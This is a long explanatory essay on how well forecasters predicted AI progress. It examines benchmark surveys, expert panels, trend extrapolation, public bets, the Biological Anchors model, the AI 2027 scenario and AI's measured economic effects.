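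These forecasters overestimated at least one new technology, facilities that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected the facilities to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

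The success of the simple rules on the whole set is weak evidence that they work for AI. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have given no chance to the actual results on the four AI questions, which were all well above 2022 levels. The trend rule could have done better, but MATH came out only in 2021, so forecasters had very little history to extend.

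An earlier series of forecasts had also been too low. Between 2021 and 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected predictions of AI benchmark scores, and the actual results on tests such as MATH were far above what AI experts and superforecasters thought likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers did better in the second year, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about world politics, where little change is often the right forecast, and the habit of expecting little change may have misled them about AI.

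### One-year forecasts for 2025

A different group did much better over a shorter period. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, raising several of the scores, so the table also gives the later starting scores. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts.

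| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

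The median forecast was more accurate than the no-change rule on all five benchmarks, even with the scores after o3 as the baseline. The gap was smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by 7 points and the no-change rule by 9. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and helped to analyse the survey, also checked the 80% prediction intervals that some people gave. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the result, which is close to the intended 80%. Fewer than 150 people gave a usable interval for any one benchmark, and they may have been more careful than the other respondents.

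The near-perfect median forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. Most people who answered before the announcement of o3 expected a score below 24% by the end of 2025, and o3 exceeded their forecasts within weeks. Those who answered afterwards expected a score that was somewhat too high. The two errors cancelled out when the organisers pooled the answers.

The shorter horizon probably contributed to the better result, because an error in the expected rate of progress had only a year to grow. Forecasters in 2022 also could not have seen the models of 2024.

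The respondents were also different. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, about three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly better than those who expected them sooner, although the difference was small enough to be chance. This gives little support to the idea that enthusiasts forecast well because progress happened to be fast.

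Knowing the latest scores and extending them probably helped more. The Cybench forecasts fit this explanation, because their median was furthest off and several people who explained their forecasts had reasoned that the test was hard, or that companies would hesitate to publish high scores on hacking tasks, without extending the trend.

### What the LEAP panel expected

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 leading AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90%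 or more.

Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared its forecasts with later results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, a level that AI had already passed by the end of 2025.

Forecasts of AI programming ability were out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Scores on this section are coarse because it has only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the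 four previous leaders had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

The panel also forecast time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most panellists expected a horizon of three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and a model reached that in April. Todd predicted six hours, which looked about right in October.

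Medians don't show how much the panellists disagreed. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on the programming test by 2030, nearly double the median expert's figure. Across all the questions with a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's uncertainty. Treating the median as the panel's view leaves out the minority whose forecasts were closest.

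The experts knew that the heads of AI companies expected much faster progress, and mostly rejected their claims. Todd thinks those leaders were the only group who tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. His comparison is informal, and the results favor the view he had argued publicly in March 2025, that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But the scores that the panel underestimated are public, and they include the ones Todd himself predicted worst.

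### Open problems in mathematics

Most experts thought that AI was decades from solving a famous open problem in mathematics. In 2000 a mathematics institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven such problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. The French mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that they "are totally inaccessible to computers" (Mint, *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*), which remained true for 26 years.

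In December 2024, AI Impacts, the group that had counted jumps in past technologies, surveyed researchers who had published in six leading AI outlets. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054, but AI did so 21 months after the survey.

AI models solved well-known mathematical problems at an increasing pace during 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists several of the earlier results. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, perhaps the best-known problem in discrete geometry. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question in algebra. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the motion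 of fluids. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. On 6 October OpenAI published solutions to at least 372 other long-standing problems.

More recent forecasts were closer, but still too slow. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Bazir's article on the panel's results gives the figure for 2030 as 20%. Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. In June 2026, the median forecast of 17 people on the forecasting website Metaculus (2024) was still December 2035. Their question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so it will resolve later than the discovery.

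Todd attributes his mistake to a belief that many experts probably shared. He thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas, which would make high scores on the first a poor guide to the second. This sensible causal theory led to a worse forecast than simply assuming that success would spread to harder problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

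The December 2024 survey is an imperfect record of expert opinion. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that only 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and that 1,580 responses were usable. The survey probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the outlets where AI Impacts found its names.

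The wording of a question could also shift forecasts more than years of progress did. The same researchers gave 2042 as the median date by which machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the date by which every occupation could be fully automated. No one can score either forecast yet, but a gap of 56 years between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that neither date deserves much trust. The first date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so in eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

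### Which stretch of the trend to extend

A forecaster who ignored expert opinion and extended a trend line still had to choose where to start it. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

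Starting from 130 points in June 2024, a forecast of the best score in June 2026 would have been 146 at the old rate and 160 at the new rate. According to Epoch AI, the actual best score that month was 162.5, from Claude Fable 5. At the old rate, the best score would not have reached that level until the middle of 2028.

Nobody could have known the new rate in June 2024. Six months later, the data showed that the trend had changed, but not how fast progress would be from then on. By December 2024 OpenAI's o1 had raised the record to 142.7, a pace of about 26 points a year since June. Extending that pace to June 2026 gives 181, which is 18 points too high. Returning to the old rate of 8 points a year gives 155, which is 8 points too low. Todd says that in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two rates and ended up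 too low.

METR's time horizons show a similar break. Epoch AI dates it to October 2024 and puts the acceleration at 40%. With that speedup, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every five, and would grow about 28-fold over two years instead of 11-fold. Both breaks roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

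A steepening curve can also mean that growth is continuously accelerating, so that any straight line will soon be too low. Epoch AI tested this by fitting several kinds of curve to part of the data and checking how well each predicted the rest. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and on those three, two separate straight lines predicted best. This supports a single change of slope rather than continuous acceleration, at least over the few years for which data exist.

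One objection is that the index has no natural unit, so a different scale could turn a bend into a straight line. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. The objection is weaker for time horizons, which METR measures in hours and which also show the bend.

Long time horizons are also harder to measure reliably. The visualisation group Globaia reports that the best horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, and that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. A forecaster may therefore be right about the trend but lack a precise measurement to confirm it. METR's headline figure uses a 50% success rate, so it is much longer than the three hours that models had reached at 80%.

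### Percentages and log-odds

A benchmark score cannot go above 100%, so it cannot rise in a straight line for long. A common solution is to use the odds, which are the share of questions a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. If the odds double at regular intervals, the score goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. The logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each time, although the score gains 2 points in the first interval and 17 in the sixth.

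Todd says he had not fully appreciated this in early 2025. Someone who sees a score double from 2% to 4% may expect a model at 10% to reach 12% next, but another doubling would take it to 20%.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on both choices. Suppose someone at the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7%, wanted to forecast the best score nine months later. They could start the trend line at the 2% scored in November 2024, before o3, or at the 24% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024. They could also draw the line in either percentages or log-odds.

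| Line starts from | Straight line in percentages | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 67% | 89% |
| 24%, after o3 | 53% | 55% |
| Actual, September 2026 | 94% | 94% |

Starting the trend line after o3 treats that model's gain as a one-time jump, while starting before it treats such jumps as part of the trend. All four forecasts were too low, but using log-odds made a large difference only with the earlier start. The forecast from the later start is also uncertain, because o3's 24% score came from OpenAI's own tests and Epoch AI measured no more than 18.7%. With 18.7%, the log-odds line gives 61%.

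Forecasts made in log-odds can be too high when a score stalls below 100%. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey reasoned that scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached the steep part of the curve and would soon be near 90%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so some problems were evidently much harder than the rest, or faulty.

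### A trend line against a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI models' probability forecasts with those of superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). AI scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in about 15 months. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

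The LEAP panel expected AI to take longer to beat the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the panel's median dates as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. On this question the superforecasters expected the earliest date, perhaps because they knew the task.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. If so, the trend line's date was a few months too late and the experts' median about four years too late, although matching superforecasters is easier than beating them.

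The result is still disputed. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, calls this a fundamental flaw. The company has not found AI models equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. A new round with human forecasters would be much better evidence than either side's argument.

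### Public bets

A few people have bet publicly on AI. In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, who had won the bet on gasoline prices, gave ChatGPT one of his economics exams and graded its answers a D. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, at even odds, that no AI would earn A's on at least five of six such exams by January 2029. In March 2023 GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam, and Caplan said he expected to lose.

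In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly depict three of five elaborate prompts, such as one for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. It had ten attempts at each prompt and had to get every detail right in at least one. Alexander claimed victory after three months. Although the prompts had been fixed in advance, his opponent disputed whether the pictures matched them, and Alexander withdrew the claim. OpenAI's GPT-4o later met the standard, and Alexander won.

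In the best-known case, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published probabilities instead of betting money. In early 2022 they each estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, gave 8%. Yudkowsky, who thought sudden leaps more likely, gave at least 16%. They could have made a bet in which Yudkowsky risked $12 to win $88. If his estimate was exactly 16%, each man would have expected to gain $4 on average.

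AI reached gold standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, though he too had thought it unlikely. Both men had given it a much higher chance than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. Christiano had given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those Olympiads, and the systems that reached gold in 2025 solved the other five problems but not the hardest.

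All three outcomes favoured the person who expected more from AI. Chance alone would produce that result one time in eight if the bets were independent coin tosses, but they were not independent, because the same advances in AI decided them all. People also choose which bets to publicise. The result of a bet with a deadline is also weak evidence of how fast AI progressed. Barnett's terms, for example, would pay him the same whether AI passed the exams in 2023 or 2028.

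The Olympiad estimates show how slowly such a record would build up. Someone who had thought Christiano and Yudkowsky equally reliable should now think there is about a two-thirds chance that Yudkowsky's view is the better guide, because he had put twice the probability on what happened. If AI had missed the gold standard, Christiano would have gained much less, because he had put 92% on that outcome and Yudkowsky 84%. He would have needed about eight such results to gain as much as Yudkowsky did from one.

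## AI forecasts built from causes: Biological Anchors and AI 2027

Some forecasters have tried to predict AI from the causes of its progress instead of extending trends in its test scores. *Biological Anchors*, published in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, extends trends in computing and spending to estimate when AI will reach human level. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, is an expert scenario with dated numbers. It describes a regime shift in which AI takes over AI research and progress suddenly speeds up.

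*Biological Anchors* and *AI 2027* test the two sides of the older dispute. If understanding a trend's causes makes extrapolation more reliable, Cotra's forecast in *Biological Anchors* should have done well. If experts can describe a break before it happens, as Wack thought, events should roughly follow *AI 2027*. Nobody can score either final date yet, because AI still can't do all the work that people do, but both works made many smaller predictions that can be checked.

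### How Biological Anchors produces a date

Cotra tried to estimate when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would probably take a machine about as intelligent as a person. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she first estimated how much computation a human brain does, and then how much it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount. The second figure is very uncertain, so she made several estimates from different starting points, the "anchors" of the title, and weighted each one.

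She then forecast how much computation developers would have. Companies spend more on training each year, a dollar buys more computation, and better algorithms get the same result with less of it. Multiplying the three growth rates gives the growth of "effective computation", and the date follows from a division:

years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

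GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose human-level AI would take 10³⁵ with the same algorithms, a trillion times as many. If computation grows 1.9-fold and algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient, both each year, effective computation grows about 2.5-fold a year. A trillionfold increase then takes about 30 years, which gives 2050. Cotra spread her probabilities over many possible requirements, and her median was also around 2050.

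### The error about algorithms

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's inputs with later data. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, found that she had been close on spending and the price of computation, and so had largely foreseen the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, whereas the actual figure was about 200%. She also left out the growing length of training runs. Effective computation actually grew 10.7-fold a year.

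The table applies these corrections to the example. Its starting rates are roughly those in a 2023 extension of Cotra's model.

| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly growth in efficiency of algorithms | Date of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (assumed) | 1.3-fold (assumed) | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 1.3-fold (assumed) | 2038 |
| 1.9-fold (assumed) | 3.0-fold (actual) | 2036 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 3.0-fold (actual) | 2032 |

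Correcting only the assumption about algorithms moves the date by about 14 years. The last date is probably too early even if the requirement is right, because companies cannot keep increasing their spending at this rate for long.

Cotra was right about what to measure, but her forecast date still depended on a trend through a few data points. Her figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of six image-recognition models. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra said she had spent the least time on this input. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for general intelligence. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, so she should have assumed faster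 progress.

The computation needed for human-level AI is even less certain. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes Alexander's favourable verdict and describes a separate project in which reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. This uncertainty matters less now because growth has been faster than Cotra assumed. A thousandfold difference in the requirement moves the date by three years at the actual growth rate, compared with about seven and a half at the rate she assumed.

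Alexander thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. But these are new forecasts, so their difference from the original doesn't yet measure its error.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI has no effect on research until it reaches human level. Tom Davidson dropped this assumption in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He estimated that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective computation as training AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. In his model, AI attracts investment and does part of the research as it crosses this gap, so effective computation grows faster.

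A 10,000-fold increase takes ten years at a constant growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. With the feedback, Davidson expected it to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. His changes moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

*Takeoff speeds update* (2025), by John Crox, started from a version of the model that put full automation of the economy at about 2040. Crox replaced the assumed growth in effective computation with Epoch AI's estimate of 12-fold a year, which moved the date to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI of 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks. This cut the computation needed for full automation by a factor of about 5,000 and, on its own, moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. The average of Crox's scenarios,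 some of which allow for slower growth, was 2030.

The first correction replaces a forecast with measurements. The second changes the date more, but it is a judgement that Crox admits is hard to ground in data.

Crox's most aggressive scenario predicted that AI would master the FrontierMath test by about the end of 2025 and do most of the work on some mathematics papers soon afterwards. AI had mastered FrontierMath by September 2026, only about nine months late. But the scenario also predicted that AI would automate every task by the end of 2026, which is far from happening. Nearly meeting a fast scenario's early milestones is therefore weak evidence that the rest will follow.

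### What AI 2027 predicts

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds models that are especially good at AI research, and each model helps build a successor that is better at it. By early 2027 AI can do all of the company's programming, and by the end of that year it is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every kind of thinking. China's government, alarmed at falling behind, gathers the country's AI companies into a single national effort.

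| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | End of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| China unites its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Best Chinese model about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months on Epoch AI's index |
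| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $38 billion | September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI can do all programming | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario in 2021, covering the five years to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander praises its accuracy but lists some misses. American limits on chip exports and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, well before Kokotajlo predicted, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. This is a better record than most five-year scenarios have, although Alexander is Kokotajlo's co-author and so not a neutral judge.

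### Measuring the pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most qualitative predictions were on pace. By July 2026, newer data had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

The simplest way to calculate such a pace is to divide the time the scenario allowed for a change by the time the change took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. AI 2027 allowed two months for the leading company to reach $500 billion, and OpenAI took six, so the pace was 2/6, or 33%.

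If a measure misses its target, a grader can instead calculate the pace of progress by dividing the actual improvement by the predicted one. SWE-bench scores were predicted to rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but rose only 2.5 points, a pace of 19%. *Checking in on AI-2027* lists a score of 80% for the same model, which would make the pace 62%, so the choice between the two published scores triples the result.

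The result also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computation, so the authors averaged each category first and then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For example, if the seven predictions about computation were exactly on pace and the other eight, in four categories, were at half pace, the average prediction would be at 73% but the average category at 60%. The authors reasonably preferred the lower figures, because they were less sure about what AI could do with computation than about how much of it companies would have.

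Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the change since February may come from grading a different set of predictions.

*AI 2027* came out 21 months before the start of 2027, when its rapid acceleration begins. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the acceleration begins at the end of 2027. At 75%, it begins in August 2027. Both dates assume that the pace will stay constant, which is trend extrapolation again.

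Some of the qualitative predictions were easy. For example, AI 2027 predicted that companies would write documents describing how their models should behave, which they were already doing. Other predictions were wrong. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap between the leading American companies was at most two months.

### The most likely year and the median year

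A scenario can run late without being a bad forecast. Todd points out that *AI 2027* describes the single most likely (modal) outcome, and that its modal date was earlier than its median date.

A forecaster might give a 20% chance that AI will automate programming in 2027, 15% for 2028, 10% for 2029, 8% for 2030, and smaller chances for each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. A scenario in which the automation happens in 2027 therefore has an 80% chance of being too early, even if all these probabilities are right.

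The authors' medians support this reading, though not perfectly. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for when programming would be automated was 2030. Alexander's announcement already had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Readers who took the title as the authors' shared best estimate were therefore misled, although nothing was hidden from them.

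### What the grades cannot show yet

AI 2027's predictions for 2025 mostly continued existing trends, so their accuracy is weak evidence about the acceleration it forecasts for 2027. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made similar predictions without the scenario's theory, and they also overestimated AI's progress on SWE-bench. World3's match with decades of growth was similarly weak evidence for the collapse it projected.

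People can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Lifland and the company Mechanize, who differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that it would still be hard to know at the end of 2026 whether the acceleration would begin in 2027.

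RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that other methods of forecasting human-level AI also have weaknesses. Surveys may partly reflect habit, since a small set of historical predictions suggests that people tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. Prediction markets tie up money for years on distant questions, and the precise definitions they need are usually easier to meet than what most people mean by human-level AI. Trend lines can mislead because developers may train their models to do well on the tests whose scores forecasters extrapolate. Heavy investment by AI companies reflects their fear of falling behind as well as their belief in their own forecasts.

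Models like Cotra's assume that enough computation will produce human-level AI, which nobody has shown. A related weakness is that the size of the largest training run can be a poor guide to progress, as it was in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released that February, yet AI kept improving quickly.

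RAND's researchers find it somewhat reassuring that all these methods now give earlier dates than they used to. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey respondents, traders and modellers were all influenced by the same impressive AI models. The researchers recommend tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, which would be a more direct sign of the shift that *AI 2027* describes.

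### Is AI speeding up AI research?

This was the scenario's worst result in the February grading, with a pace of 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the authors attributed the low figure mostly to a mistake about the starting point. They had written the scenario before METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had worked 20% faster. The authors then lowered their estimate for early 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, they thought that by late 2025 AI was speeding up research about as much as they had originally believed it was at the start of the year.

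Estimates for 2026 are higher but vary widely. A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of four times, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. METR's earlier trial is a reason to doubt such impressions. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt is evidently unconvinced by the fourfold figure. In an essay listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he says he would radically shorten his forecasts if it were true.

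This disagreement affects the forecast date. In their August update, Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thinks that this quantity doubles every five months, and that AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers when the speed-up reaches 20. The table keeps his doubling time and threshold and changes only the starting point.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Source | Reaches 20 in |
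|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR, low estimate | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | METR, high estimate | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo was encouraged that two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on time horizons, gave similar dates. But he chose the assumptions for all three, and the update says that its authors may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fit their existing views.

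Faster programming also does not speed up research by the same factor. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and becomes four times as fast, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5% of the original time, which makes research only 1.6 times as fast. Google's AlphaEvolve system made one piece of the software used to train Gemini 23% faster, but this shortened training by only about 1%, according to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. For the same reason, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of research speed. The Observer reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool, put that share at "pretty much 100%" in January 2026, but a company can have AI write all its code and still have to wait for experiments to finish.

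If AI were speeding up research substantially, its capabilities should also be improving faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that Epoch AI's capability index was growing by 15 points a year in August 2026, the same rate as after its slope changed in 2024. That is evidence against a large new acceleration, but not a small one. Progress that was 10% faster would add only 1.5 points in a year, less than one unusually good model can add.

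In October 2026, Google DeepMind similarly reported no significant speed-up in its own work, according to the news site Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, though one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computation and organisational investment.

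A few weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit, telling the *Financial Times* that its growing role in building its successors was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But he didn't explain how, and he also credited decisions made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change, as Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports.

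Both statements could be true. RAND's researchers note that progress may need more automation just to keep its current pace. If each year's advance takes 30% more research than the last, and AI lets the same staff do 30% more, AI is contributing a lot but progress is no faster. The October report is the better evidence on speed because it compared progress with an earlier trend, while Kavukcuoglu offered no measurement and needed to reassure investors about $205 billion of spending.

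## The economic effects of AI: fast revenue, slow growth statistics

Forecasters underestimated both AI companies' revenue and what their models could do. In the AI Digest survey that closed in January 2025, the median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, it was $30.4 billion. Yet people who expected AI to have little effect on American output and employment by now have been roughly right. Todd was too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics, but he correctly predicted that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while.

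An outdated starting figure explains only a small part of the error in the revenue forecasts. The survey put combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

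Later forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

AI companies are still small next to the whole economy. American GDP is more than $30 trillion, so revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of it, and some of that revenue comes from customers abroad. A forecaster could be wrong by half about AI revenue and still be right about economic growth. AI may be worth much more to its users than they pay for it, but that value is harder to find in the statistics.

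### What the American figures show

US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, according to the government's revised estimate, and unemployment was 4.0% in November. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

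AI may have contributed to this acceleration, but it probably did not start it. In a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson found that productivity began to grow faster in mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small. Americans had been changing jobs and founding companies at an unusual rate since the pandemic, which fits the timing better.

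Syverson also checked whether productivity had sped up most in the industries that use AI most, such as finance and information. It had, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, since its productivity sped up a lot even though it uses little AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping an industry because it doesn't fit.

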